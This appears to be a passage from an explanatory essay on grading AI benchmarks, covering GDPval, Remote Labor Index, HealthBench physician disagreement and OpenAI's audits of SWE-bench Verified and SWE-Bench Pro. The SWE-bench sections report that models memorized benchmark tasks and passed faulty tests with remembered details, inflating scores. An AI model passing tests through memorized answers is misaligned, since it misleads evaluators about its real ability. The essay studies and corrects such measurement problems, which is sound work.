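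The testing company Artificial Analysis drops the professional altogether. Its version, GDPval-AA, uses the same 220 tasks but compares models' outputs with each other. The first version had a single AI grader, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. As Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains, each comparison now goes to one of three graders, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The company converts the results into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other:

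expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A model rated 150 points above another wins about 70% of the time. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The three are effectively tied, since each rating has a margin of about 26 points and a 9-point gap predicts a win rate of 51%. The graders don't seem to favour their own companies' models in any simple way. Two of the three come from companies with no grader on the panel, and none of the top fifteen entries is from OpenAI.

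These ratings cannot show whether any of the work is good enough to use. They also depend on where the company fixes the scale, which it currently does by setting one DeepSeek model at 1600. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rating of 1606 under an earlier version, so the difference between that rating and 1866 does not measure progress.

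### Would a client accept it?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked their graders a more practical question. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the benchmark from 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers past work for $41 on average. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took over 100 hours.

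Graders look at the professional's work and then score the model's from 1 to 3. The model's work gets a 1 if a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work, a 2 if a client would accept it and it meets the brief as well as the professional's, and a 3 if it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5% on the freelance projects, a month after Claude Opus 4.1 had won or tied nearly half of its comparisons on GDPval. Differences between the tasks seem more likely to explain this than a stricter standard. The freelance projects are longer and include much more design, audio and video, while GDPval leans towards documents, spreadsheets and slides. Freelance work that is slightly less polished than the professional's can still get a 2, whereas on GDPval it would usually lose.

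In its November 2026 launch announcement, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. But nearly all the outputs they graded failed, and two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of outputs would agree 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The figure is therefore little evidence of whether graders agree on which outputs succeed. At an acceptance rate of 41%, chance agreement would be only 52%, so a new agreement figure measured at that rate would be far more informative.

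### Comparing first and writing criteria later

Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but found that an output, particularly in design, could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. A grader who compares whole pieces of work can take account of a fault that nobody listed, such as the advice to withhold rent in the lease letter. Comparison also helps when almost every output fails. No agent in their study had an automation rate above 2.5%, but when graders compared the agents' outputs with each other, the results showed steady progress that was barely visible in that rate.

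But graders who compare outputs still apply criteria, and without a rubric there is no written record of how those criteria change. A lawyer who has read fifty memos by models may start to expect a polished layout, or grow tired of it. Graders could therefore have applied different standards in 2025, when the result was 47.6%, and in 2026, when it was 84.9%, even though the requests and the professionals' work are the same. Mixing some old pairs in with the new ones would show whether the standards had changed.

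The standard also depends on who produced the comparison work. In GDPval, that person also wrote the request, so they knew exactly what it meant. A second professional, working only from the request, might well win less than half the time against them. Patwardhan and colleagues report no such score, so the usual interpretation of a 50% win rate as matching a professional's performance is a guess.

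A single preference also reflects both the substance of the work and its appearance. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its layouts and correct any errors before submitting, its win rate rose by 5 points, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. A client would value the cleaner files, but someone who saw only the higher win rate might think the model's analysis had improved.

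Artificial Analysis has since built a benchmark, AA-Briefcase, that separates the two. It uses yes-or-no criteria for whether the model followed instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. It then compares outputs once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. An evaluator with unsettled criteria could work towards the same arrangement by starting with overall comparisons, collecting the graders' reasons and turning recurring faults into criteria. She could keep using comparison for the qualities she still can't define.

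## Physicians disagree over the same criteria: HealthBench

HealthBench is a benchmark of conversations about health that OpenAI released in 2025. A model writes the next reply in a conversation, and an automated grader checks it against criteria that physicians wrote. To see how far it could trust the grader, OpenAI also had physicians judge replies against some of the criteria, and it published their individual verdicts. GDPval's graders had no fixed criteria and, unsurprisingly, often disagreed. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the cases, even though they judged one written criterion at a time and only had to choose between "met" and "not met".

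*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses the published verdicts to look for the source of these splits. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one reply to one conversation, paired with one of 34 criteria. Most cases (94.1%) have two verdicts, each from a different physician, and the rest have three to five. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of verdicts and disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

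In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) quote one of the criteria in full. A reply fails it by asking the user follow-up questions or by naming information that would help the model give a better answer. If a reply gives complete advice on a sore throat and ends with "Let me know if you also have a fever," one physician may count the last sentence as a request for information and another may take it as politeness.

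### Dividing up the variance

If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the verdicts vary around an average of 0.77. Variance measures that spread as the average squared distance from the mean, which here is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.18. Variance decomposition works out how much of the spread goes with each known feature of the verdicts. If some physicians say "met" far more often than others, part of it goes with the physician. If replies nearly always meet one criterion and seldom meet another, part of it goes with the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model of this form:

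verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

They interpret the result with terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Level noise is the difference between graders' average severity. Pattern noise is the difference in how individual graders respond to particular cases. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram. This is pattern noise because the doctor does it consistently. If the same doctor attributes a patient's chest pain to a muscle strain because the clinic is running late, that is occasion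 noise, and the doctor might decide differently on another day.

The physician's share, which corresponds to level noise, is only 2.4%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Adjusting for each physician's leniency would therefore achieve almost nothing here.

A physician may still be strict on one criterion and lenient on another. When the researchers added a term for each combination of physician and criterion, the share of variance attributed to the criterion fell by about half. Around 8% of the variance therefore seems to come from physicians applying particular criteria in their own way, over three times the share from general leniency. Discussing one criterion at a time might reduce this variation.

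### What the remainder contains

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% of the variance as pattern noise and occasion noise, and conclude that physician disagreement is overwhelmingly specific to the case. But their model has no term for the case. If two physicians judged 100 replies against one criterion, and both passed the same 77 and failed the same 23, they would never disagree. Their verdicts would still vary from reply to reply, because some replies are good and some are bad. Since the physicians are equally lenient and there is only one criterion, all of that variance would fall in the remainder.

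The remainder therefore mixes disagreement with true differences between replies. Approximate arithmetic can separate the two, by treating every case as if exactly two physicians had judged it. A pair of matching verdicts has a variance of 0, and a split pair (a 1 and a 0) has a sample variance of 0.5. With 22.5% of pairs split,

variance within cases ≈ 0.225 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

out of a total of about 0.18. Roughly 60% of the variance is then disagreement about the same reply, and the other 40% comes from differences between cases. Taking out the shares for physicians and criteria leaves a remainder made up of about 60 percentage points of disagreement and 22 of differences between replies. The disagreement is still large, but it is clearly less than 81.8%.

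The same figures give an approximate kappa of 0.36, since two physicians agree on 77.5% of cases and would agree on 64.6% by chance.

Treating all cases as pairs seems to introduce little error. It implies a macro F1 of about 0.68 between two physicians, and *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, reports 0.672 for physicians compared with one another on the same 29,511 cases.

Physicians can agree more than this when the question is narrower. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers to clinical questions were correct, and the average kappa between two physicians was 0.61. *MeditronFO* reports a kappa of 0.22 between pairs of clinicians who chose the better of two medical answers or called them equal. The comparison is loose because the three studies used different answers and different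 physicians, but it gives no reason to expect that physicians would agree if they compared pairs of answers instead of applying criteria.

### Which cases divide physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled the disagreements directly, and those results don't depend on what the remainder contains. The criterion explains 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree, depending on the method. They take this to mean that better criteria would help only slightly.

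A small percentage of explained variance can still reflect a difference that matters, because a single yes-or-no outcome is hard to predict. A yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 22.5% has a variance of 0.174, and 3.9% of that (the researchers' figure for simple splits) is 0.0068. The square root is 0.08, so split rates for individual criteria typically lie about 8 points above or below the average. One criterion may divide physicians in 14% of cases and another in 31%, and an evaluator would want to start with the second. Across HealthBench's seven groups of cases, the rate ranges from 19.2% for cases about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for cases about asking the user for more information.

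Physicians disagree most about replies of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of "met" verdicts and found that physicians agree about replies that are clearly good or clearly bad. This is partly true by construction, because when two physicians split, the case's pass rate is exactly 50%, which counts as middling. In a version of the analysis designed to reduce this circularity, the variance explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, but the relationship remained. Other medical judgements follow the same pattern. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists' agreement was 75.3% overall and 48% for borderline cases.

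As with GDPval, an agreement figure therefore depends partly on the models that wrote the replies.

The most useful result concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by whether the right answer was uncertain, and why. Uncertainty is reducible if the user left something out or phrased the question ambiguously, and irreducible if medicine has no settled answer. The labels cover 8,526 cases.

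| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split were about 2.55 times as high when information was missing as when nothing was uncertain. The odds are the split rate divided by the rate of agreement, which gives 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 with missing information and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15 with no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, presumably because physicians can agree that a reply should admit that the evidence is mixed. But when the user hasn't given an age or mentioned other medicines, each physician may picture a different patient.

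*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a much smaller study, also found disagreement between physicians. Two oncologists independently labelled 50 cases from a cancer benchmark and differed on 16, seven of them because clinical information was missing.

Borgohain and Mariathas recommend filling such gaps, but their evidence does not show that this would work, because they compared different conversations without adding the missing facts to any of them. They also don't report adjusting for differences in criteria between the groups. Criteria about asking for information naturally apply to conversations that lack it, and physicians disagree most in those cases, so some of the effect may come from the criteria.

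Little else helped predict which cases would split physicians. No two medical specialties differed reliably in their split rates, and physicians agreed no more often on cases that seemed to fall within their own specialty, although the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician received. A model that used simple features, such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, ranked a split case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used the meaning of the full text did no better than guessing. For now, the practical way to find out which cases divide physicians is to have at least two of them grade each case.

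### How many graders are enough

If the disagreement is random, more graders will average it out. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Evans (2021), in *Spearman-Brown formula*, writes out for tests with more or fewer questions, also works for graders. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For verdicts of this kind, kappa approximates one grader's reliability, r. With r = 0.36, the combined reliability of three graders is 3 × 0.36 / (1 + 2 × 0.36) ≈ 0.63.

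| Graders per case | Reliability of the average verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.90 |

Reliability here is the correlation expected between the averages of two separate panels of the same size. With HealthBench's usual two graders it is 0.53, so a second pair of physicians would often reach a different result on the same case. Each additional grader raises reliability by less than the one before. Going from one grader to three adds 0.27, while going from eight to sixteen adds 0.08.

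An evaluator can estimate r before paying for the full set of grades. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings by AI models, uses a pilot of 30 drawings to estimate the reliability of one rater, then calculates how many raters each criterion needs for a reliability of at least 0.75. In one worked example, creativity needed 12 raters, and whether the rater could recognise the subject needed 8.

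Calling in a third grader only when the first two disagree would take about 6,600 extra verdicts on HealthBench, compared with nearly 30,000 for a third opinion on every case. In the German study of clinical questions, one more rating produced a majority for 2,537 of the 2,770 answers (91.6%) that earlier ratings had left unresolved. The majority can still be wrong, however, and no third opinion is sought when the first two physicians make the same mistake.

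Adding graders per case is also the wrong choice if the evaluator only wants a model's average score. Suppose she can collect 6,000 verdicts and can easily write more cases. With the approximate variances above, one grader on each of 6,000 cases gives the average a standard error of about 0.5 points, compared with about 0.7 for three graders on each of 2,000 cases and 0.9 for five on each of 1,200. Extra graders help when she wants to know which replies failed, because she then has to judge each case separately. They can also help when she compares the whole spread of verdicts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, with measures sensitive to that spread, collecting more responses per item was an efficient way to reach statistically significant results.

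### Disagreement as error and as information

Averaging graders' verdicts makes sense if there is a right verdict and their errors are random. Dlugos and colleagues take this view of medical decisions and define noise as "unwanted random variability". They imagine two men with the same chest pain who visit the same clinic. One is diagnosed with muscle strain and the other is referred for an angiogram. That difference is hard to defend as a diversity of perspectives, since the care a patient gets shouldn't depend on who is on duty.

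On the other view, some disagreement contains useful information that averaging removes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish errors, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click, from legitimate differences of judgement. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, but the researchers argue that legitimate differences cannot and should not be eliminated. They want datasets to include every grader's verdict. When a single decision is required, they point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

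*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to messages about mental health, scoring eight qualities from 1 to 5. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes calibrating through practice ratings and discussion. The reliability of a single rater was 0.269 overall, or 0.525 for all three together by the Spearman-Brown formula. Single-rater reliability was 0.087 for "boundaries", which measured how clear the reply was about the limits of an AI.

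The disagreement over boundaries was systematic. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, C said that to score high, a reply had to state outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The average of a 4 and a 2 is 3, which matches neither standard. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more precise, but the result would still depend on how many of them thought like A and how many like C.

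Jafari and colleagues conclude that further calibration or discussion could not resolve this disagreement, because one expert would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. Their argument is convincing for a single score but not for the rubric as a whole. C's rule and A's are both simple enough for anyone to check. If the rubric had one criterion for "states that it is an AI and not a professional" and another for "suggests professional help", the two psychiatrists would probably agree on most verdicts. They would still disagree about how many points each criterion deserves, but the evaluator could see that disagreement and report scores under both sets of weights.

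Three psychiatrists are too few to establish how common such conflicts are, and HealthBench's physicians gave no comparable interviews. No one in either study judged the same reply twice, so we don't know how often these experts would have disagreed with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own verdict on borderline biopsies only 53% of the time. From this they guess that occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times, could make up 20% to 40% of their remainder.

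An evaluator could help determine which view fits her own data by having physicians regrade, say, 100 of their old cases after a month. Two different physicians agree on 77.5% of HealthBench cases. If physicians agree with their own earlier verdicts about 78% of the time, they disagree with each other hardly more than with themselves, and the evaluator should average their verdicts. If they agree with their own verdicts 97% of the time, they hold stable and different standards, and the evaluator should ask them what those are.

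### From a split verdict to a better criterion

Two physicians might disagree about whether a reply meets the invented criterion "Recommends prompt medical attention" when it tells a user with a bad cough to see a doctor if the cough gets worse. An evaluator who sees the split as error will keep the standard and try to get it applied more consistently. She might define "prompt" as within two days, add the cough as an example, retrain her graders and take a majority verdict on any remaining splits.

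If the disagreement is informative, she has to ask both physicians for their reasons before changing the wording. They may have read "recommends" differently, with one accepting conditional advice and the other not. If so, she has to choose a reading that suits the benchmark's purpose. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a few human verdicts or the original instructions to settle what they mean, because an AI editor working without human labels can't determine which reading the physicians intended.

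The physicians may instead disagree because the conversation leaves out facts about the user. If one pictured a healthy 25-year-old and the other a 70-year-old smoker, rewording "prompt" would not make them agree, but adding the user's age and history to the task would. However, a benchmark may leave such facts out on purpose, to test whether the model asks for them. The criterion should then name the facts that the reply has to ask about, because adding them to the task would defeat the purpose of the test.

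Physicians may also disagree about whether a requirement belongs in the rubric, and measuring their agreement on verdicts doesn't detect this. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, describe a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case. They had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers, which met 10.19 of the 30 criteria on average. The physicians may have written too briefly, but the rubrics may also include many points that a practising doctor wouldn't think worth mentioning.

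Some disagreements will remain after all of this, and the evaluator can then report them. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise how urgently someone needs care, uses physicians' agreement to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. It scores accuracy on the clear cases and checks whether the model's uncertainty matches the physicians' on the ambiguous ones. A benchmark with only two graders per case can simply report how often both, one or neither marked the criterion as met. If two physicians had graded every HealthBench case, those shares would be about 66%, 22% and 12%, for an average score of 77%. A model whose replies satisfied both physicians in 77% of cases and neither in 23% would have the same average, but its developers would have nearly twice as many undisputed failures to fix.

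## A coding benchmark and its two successors: SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix faults in real software, uses software tests as its only criteria. A program runs the tests and returns pass or fail, so nobody has to interpret the criteria first, as HealthBench's physicians did. OpenAI nevertheless abandoned two successive versions of the benchmark in 2026, SWE-bench Verified in February and SWE-Bench Pro in July, after finding that many of the tests failed correct solutions. Developers had written those tests to check one particular solution, but the benchmark applied them to every solution.

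### From a bug report to a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from the records of 12 popular open-source projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature posts a report, called an issue. A developer who wants to resolve it submits a change to the code, called a pull request, often with new tests to show that the change works. Once the project accepts the change, the issue can serve as a task's instructions, the old code as the materials, the developer's change as the reference solution and the tests as the criteria.

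The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and filtered them automatically. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the test files. Then they ran the tests with and without the developer's change, and dropped any pull request where no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

The model receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. It never sees the tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the developer's change, check the fix itself, and 60% of the tasks have only one. Other tests, typically about 50, check that the model hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

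The filtering guarantees that the developer's solution passes, but not that a good engineer who has read only the issue could, and nobody read the tasks to check. Some of the tests don't let a model solve the problem in its own way, though Jimenez and colleagues listed that freedom as one of the benchmark's strengths.

### A missing name and two extra bugs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) illustrates two ways a test can be unfair. The task pylint-4551 comes from a project with a tool for drawing diagrams of Python code. Programmers can note in their code what type of value a variable should hold, and the issue is a request to show those notes in the diagrams. The developer who did this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue.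 A model that produces the right diagrams without a function of that name gets an error before any test can check them.

The task sympy-18199 involves a function in a mathematics library that looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The developer's pull request fixed this issue and two others, and the tests cover all three, but the model receives only the one about zero. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed tests for the other two.

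OpenAI calls tests narrow if they reject some correct solutions, as in the pylint task, and wide if they check work that nobody requested, as in the sympy task. To repair such tasks, an evaluator could either rewrite the tests or add the missing information (the function's name or the two missing issues) to the instructions, much as PaperBench gives agents an addendum. OpenAI instead removed faulty tasks, which is quicker but depends on reviewers finding them.

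### The 2024 repair

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with the benchmark's original designers to screen its tasks. OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge how well models could work autonomously, and worried that impossible tasks would make the models look less capable than they were.

OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks very carefully and used them as a test for prospective reviewers, who had to pass it and received detailed feedback on their answers. The test resembles the qualifying scripts that examination boards give to markers, although OpenAI doesn't describe any hidden checks on reviewers after they passed. In total, 93 developers experienced in Python reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks.

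For each task, the reviewers judged whether the issue gave enough information and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 3, where 0 and 1 meant no problem or a minor one, and 2 and 3 meant that the task should be removed. They could also report other major faults, and they estimated how long a developer would need for the fix. Three people labelled each task separately, and the most severe label was used, so a task with labels of 0, 0 and 2 was removed.

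Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an inadequate issue and 61.1% had unfair tests. Only 68.3% failed the screening for any reason, so at least 31% must have had both problems. About 540 tasks passed. OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, including as many as possible that would take more than an hour. It also published the reviewers' labels for all the tasks they screened.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise may come from an easier mix of tasks, since fewer than 10% of the Verified tasks take over an hour, compared with about 22% before. But when OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty, scores had risen within those groups too. This supports OpenAI's view that it had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

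But the scores also suggest that the filter removed many solvable tasks. If none of the removed 68.3% were solvable, GPT-4o's score would have risen from 16% to about 50% (0.16 / 0.317). It rose to only 33.2%, so GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the removed tasks, assuming that the 500 are typical of those that survived. OpenAI accepts that its filter was probably overzealous, but thinks the added confidence in the remaining tasks justifies this.

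### What three reviewers miss

Suppose each reviewer independently spots half of all flawed tasks. The chance that all three miss a particular flaw is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125,

so one flawed task in eight still passes. If a majority had to agree before removing a task, half of the flawed tasks would pass, which is no better than using a single reviewer.

The worst-label rule lets one mistaken reviewer remove a sound task. The table below shows an invented example with 1,000 tasks, 600 of them flawed, in which each reviewer also objects to 10% of the sound tasks.

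| Rule | Flawed tasks kept | Sound tasks kept | Flawed share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 300 | 360 | 45% |
| Majority of three decides | 300 | 389 | 44% |
| Worst of three labels decides | 75 | 292 | 20% |

The rule is worth using when tasks are plentiful, as they were here. It discards about a quarter of the sound tasks but cuts the share of flawed ones by more than half. An evaluator with only 60 tasks that each took an expert a week might prefer to discuss every objection and repair the task.

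The calculation assumes that reviewers miss different flaws. If half the flaws are obvious to everyone and the other half are invisible to everyone, each reviewer still spots half, but the worst-label rule keeps 300 flawed tasks instead of 75. Flaws in tests are probably somewhere in between. The reviewers have all just read the developer's solution, so they may all find the name `get_annotation` natural. Someone who has seen ten good solutions fail because of that name is much more likely to object to it.

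### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked any problem they reported.

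OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. Of these, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other problems. Three reviewers had checked each of the 82 during the 2024 screening, and none had considered any of them bad enough to remove.

If no model can pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score is

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

A model at 80.9% would then be solving about 97% of the sound tasks, and the benchmark would have almost nothing left to measure.

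Models have since scored well above that ceiling. A table in R&D World (2026), compiled from the companies' own documents, gives 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Even if Claude Mythos 5 solved every sound task, a score of 95.5% means it also passed at least 59 of the 82 faulty ones. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had not been sure that 93.9% was possible.

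OpenAI had described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a few passes would not contradict the audit, but 59 is a lot. The engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. A strong model may also guess an unstated requirement from a project's conventions, such as how its developers name similar functions, or it may have seen the answer.

### Models that had seen the answers

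OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. The model added it, and its written reasoning included the detail that the parameter might have been introduced around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's description, solution and tests, and it had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce details that it should not have had. After each turn, another AI model judged how much new information had come out. Because GPT-5 could have given the answer away in its questions, OpenAI also used AI to check the apparently strong cases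 of contamination for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models had memorized at least some tasks. Gemini, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the issue and the exact change to the code. Claude repeated a developer's comment word for word. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, so readers can't work out how much memorization raised any model's score. Extracting an answer through 15 turns of questioning also doesn't prove that a model would use it in an ordinary attempt.

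Anthropic addressed that question for Mythos Preview by examining the model's solutions. According to a third-party summary of the model's system card, also titled *SWE-bench*, an AI auditor estimated the probability that each solution had been memorised. The auditor looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and allowed for similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic concluded that contamination did not explain the model's improvement.

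The method is sensible, but it is better at detecting copied solutions than copied hints. A model that has memorized only the name `get_annotation` can write all of the code itself, so its solution will look original. It will still pass a test that an equally skilled model without that memory would fail. Narrow tests and contamination therefore make each other worse, because a model that has seen the answer can learn details that the tests require but the task description omits.

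### Tests that pass bad work

The February audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, leaving the other 362 unreviewed. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it can't find tests that accept incorrect ones, because the model passes those tasks and they aren't selected for review.

Other researchers have found many such tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) showed that a solution can pass every test the developers wrote and still be wrong. Of the solutions that were certainly wrong, 36.4% were wrong because they made an additional change to how the program behaved. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stronger tests for 251 of the 500 Verified tasks and reran 11,041 solutions that had passed. About 20% of them (2,184) failed the new tests.

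Stronger tests bring back the original danger, because an added check may catch a real fault but may also enforce a detail that the issue never required. SWE-ABS found that its own tests were overfitted in 53 tasks, and had to correct them before reporting these results. The project's maintainers might also reject a correct solution for reasons that no test covers.

The 83.6% ceiling therefore accounts only for unfair tests, which push scores down. Lenient tests push scores up, so a score of 80% could understate or overstate how often the model's work is correct. An audit meant to correct the score has to sample successes as well as failures.

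### SWE-Bench Pro and a second retraction

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. These tasks also come from the history of software projects, some of them private. The designers tried to deal with unstated details by adding a list of requirements to the issue.

The day after the recommendation, an independent auditor posted a warning on the forum LessWrong, based on an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks with help from Claude. Many of the tests were too lenient. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both of the relevant tests supplied one. Another test required a wrong answer. It checked a filter called "is not one of", which should return true for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4. A bug in the project at the time made the filter return false, and the benchmark had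 copied the test that expected that result, so a model that wrote the filter correctly would fail. The added requirements were also sometimes excessive, listing details that no test checked.

A random sample was the right choice for this purpose because it included tasks that models were passing. OpenAI had tested Pro for contamination before recommending it and found less than in Verified, but it did not publish a comparable review of Pro's tests until July.

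OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that review. By then, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. AI agents with access to the code ran the tests and investigated failed attempts, repeating the process several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five trained engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

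The engineers formed their own opinions from the instructions, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis. This was a useful precaution, since supervisors in the study of A-level marking seem to have been swayed by marks they could see. Both reviews sorted the problems into four main kinds.

| Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct work fails because it differs in some unstated detail |
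| Underspecified instructions | Correct work fails because the tests check a requirement that the model couldn't infer |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete work passes |
| Misleading instructions | The model follows the instructions and fails |

The engineers and the AI-assisted review differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. OpenAI takes the AI-assisted review's lower total as a sign that the review was conservative. OpenAI finally estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

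This estimate assumes that all 445 tasks the filter didn't flag are sound. If a tenth of them were also broken, the number of broken tasks would rise from the engineers' 249 to about 293, or 40% of the benchmark. Giving the engineers a random sample of unflagged tasks, mixed in with the flagged ones, would have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed.

As with Verified, some tasks judged broken can still be passed. The engineers found faults that should make tasks harder to pass in about 25% of them, setting aside the 9.4% with low-coverage tests. If no model could pass that 25%, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but models had already reached 80.3%. Some models evidently guessed or remembered what the instructions left out. A high score on Pro therefore partly reflects guessing or memory, and a model that did what it was asked may score low.

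OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks from scratch. The tests could then accept any correct solution, and the answers wouldn't already be online. But people who write new tests can make the same mistakes, as the SWE-ABS researchers did, so the new tasks would need the same kind of audit.

### Finding wrong answers through agreement

Benchmarks with a fixed answer to each question have a similar problem, because the answer key can be wrong. The best-known case is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from law to physics. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), researchers rechecked 5,700 of the questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Their corrected version is called MMLU-Redux.

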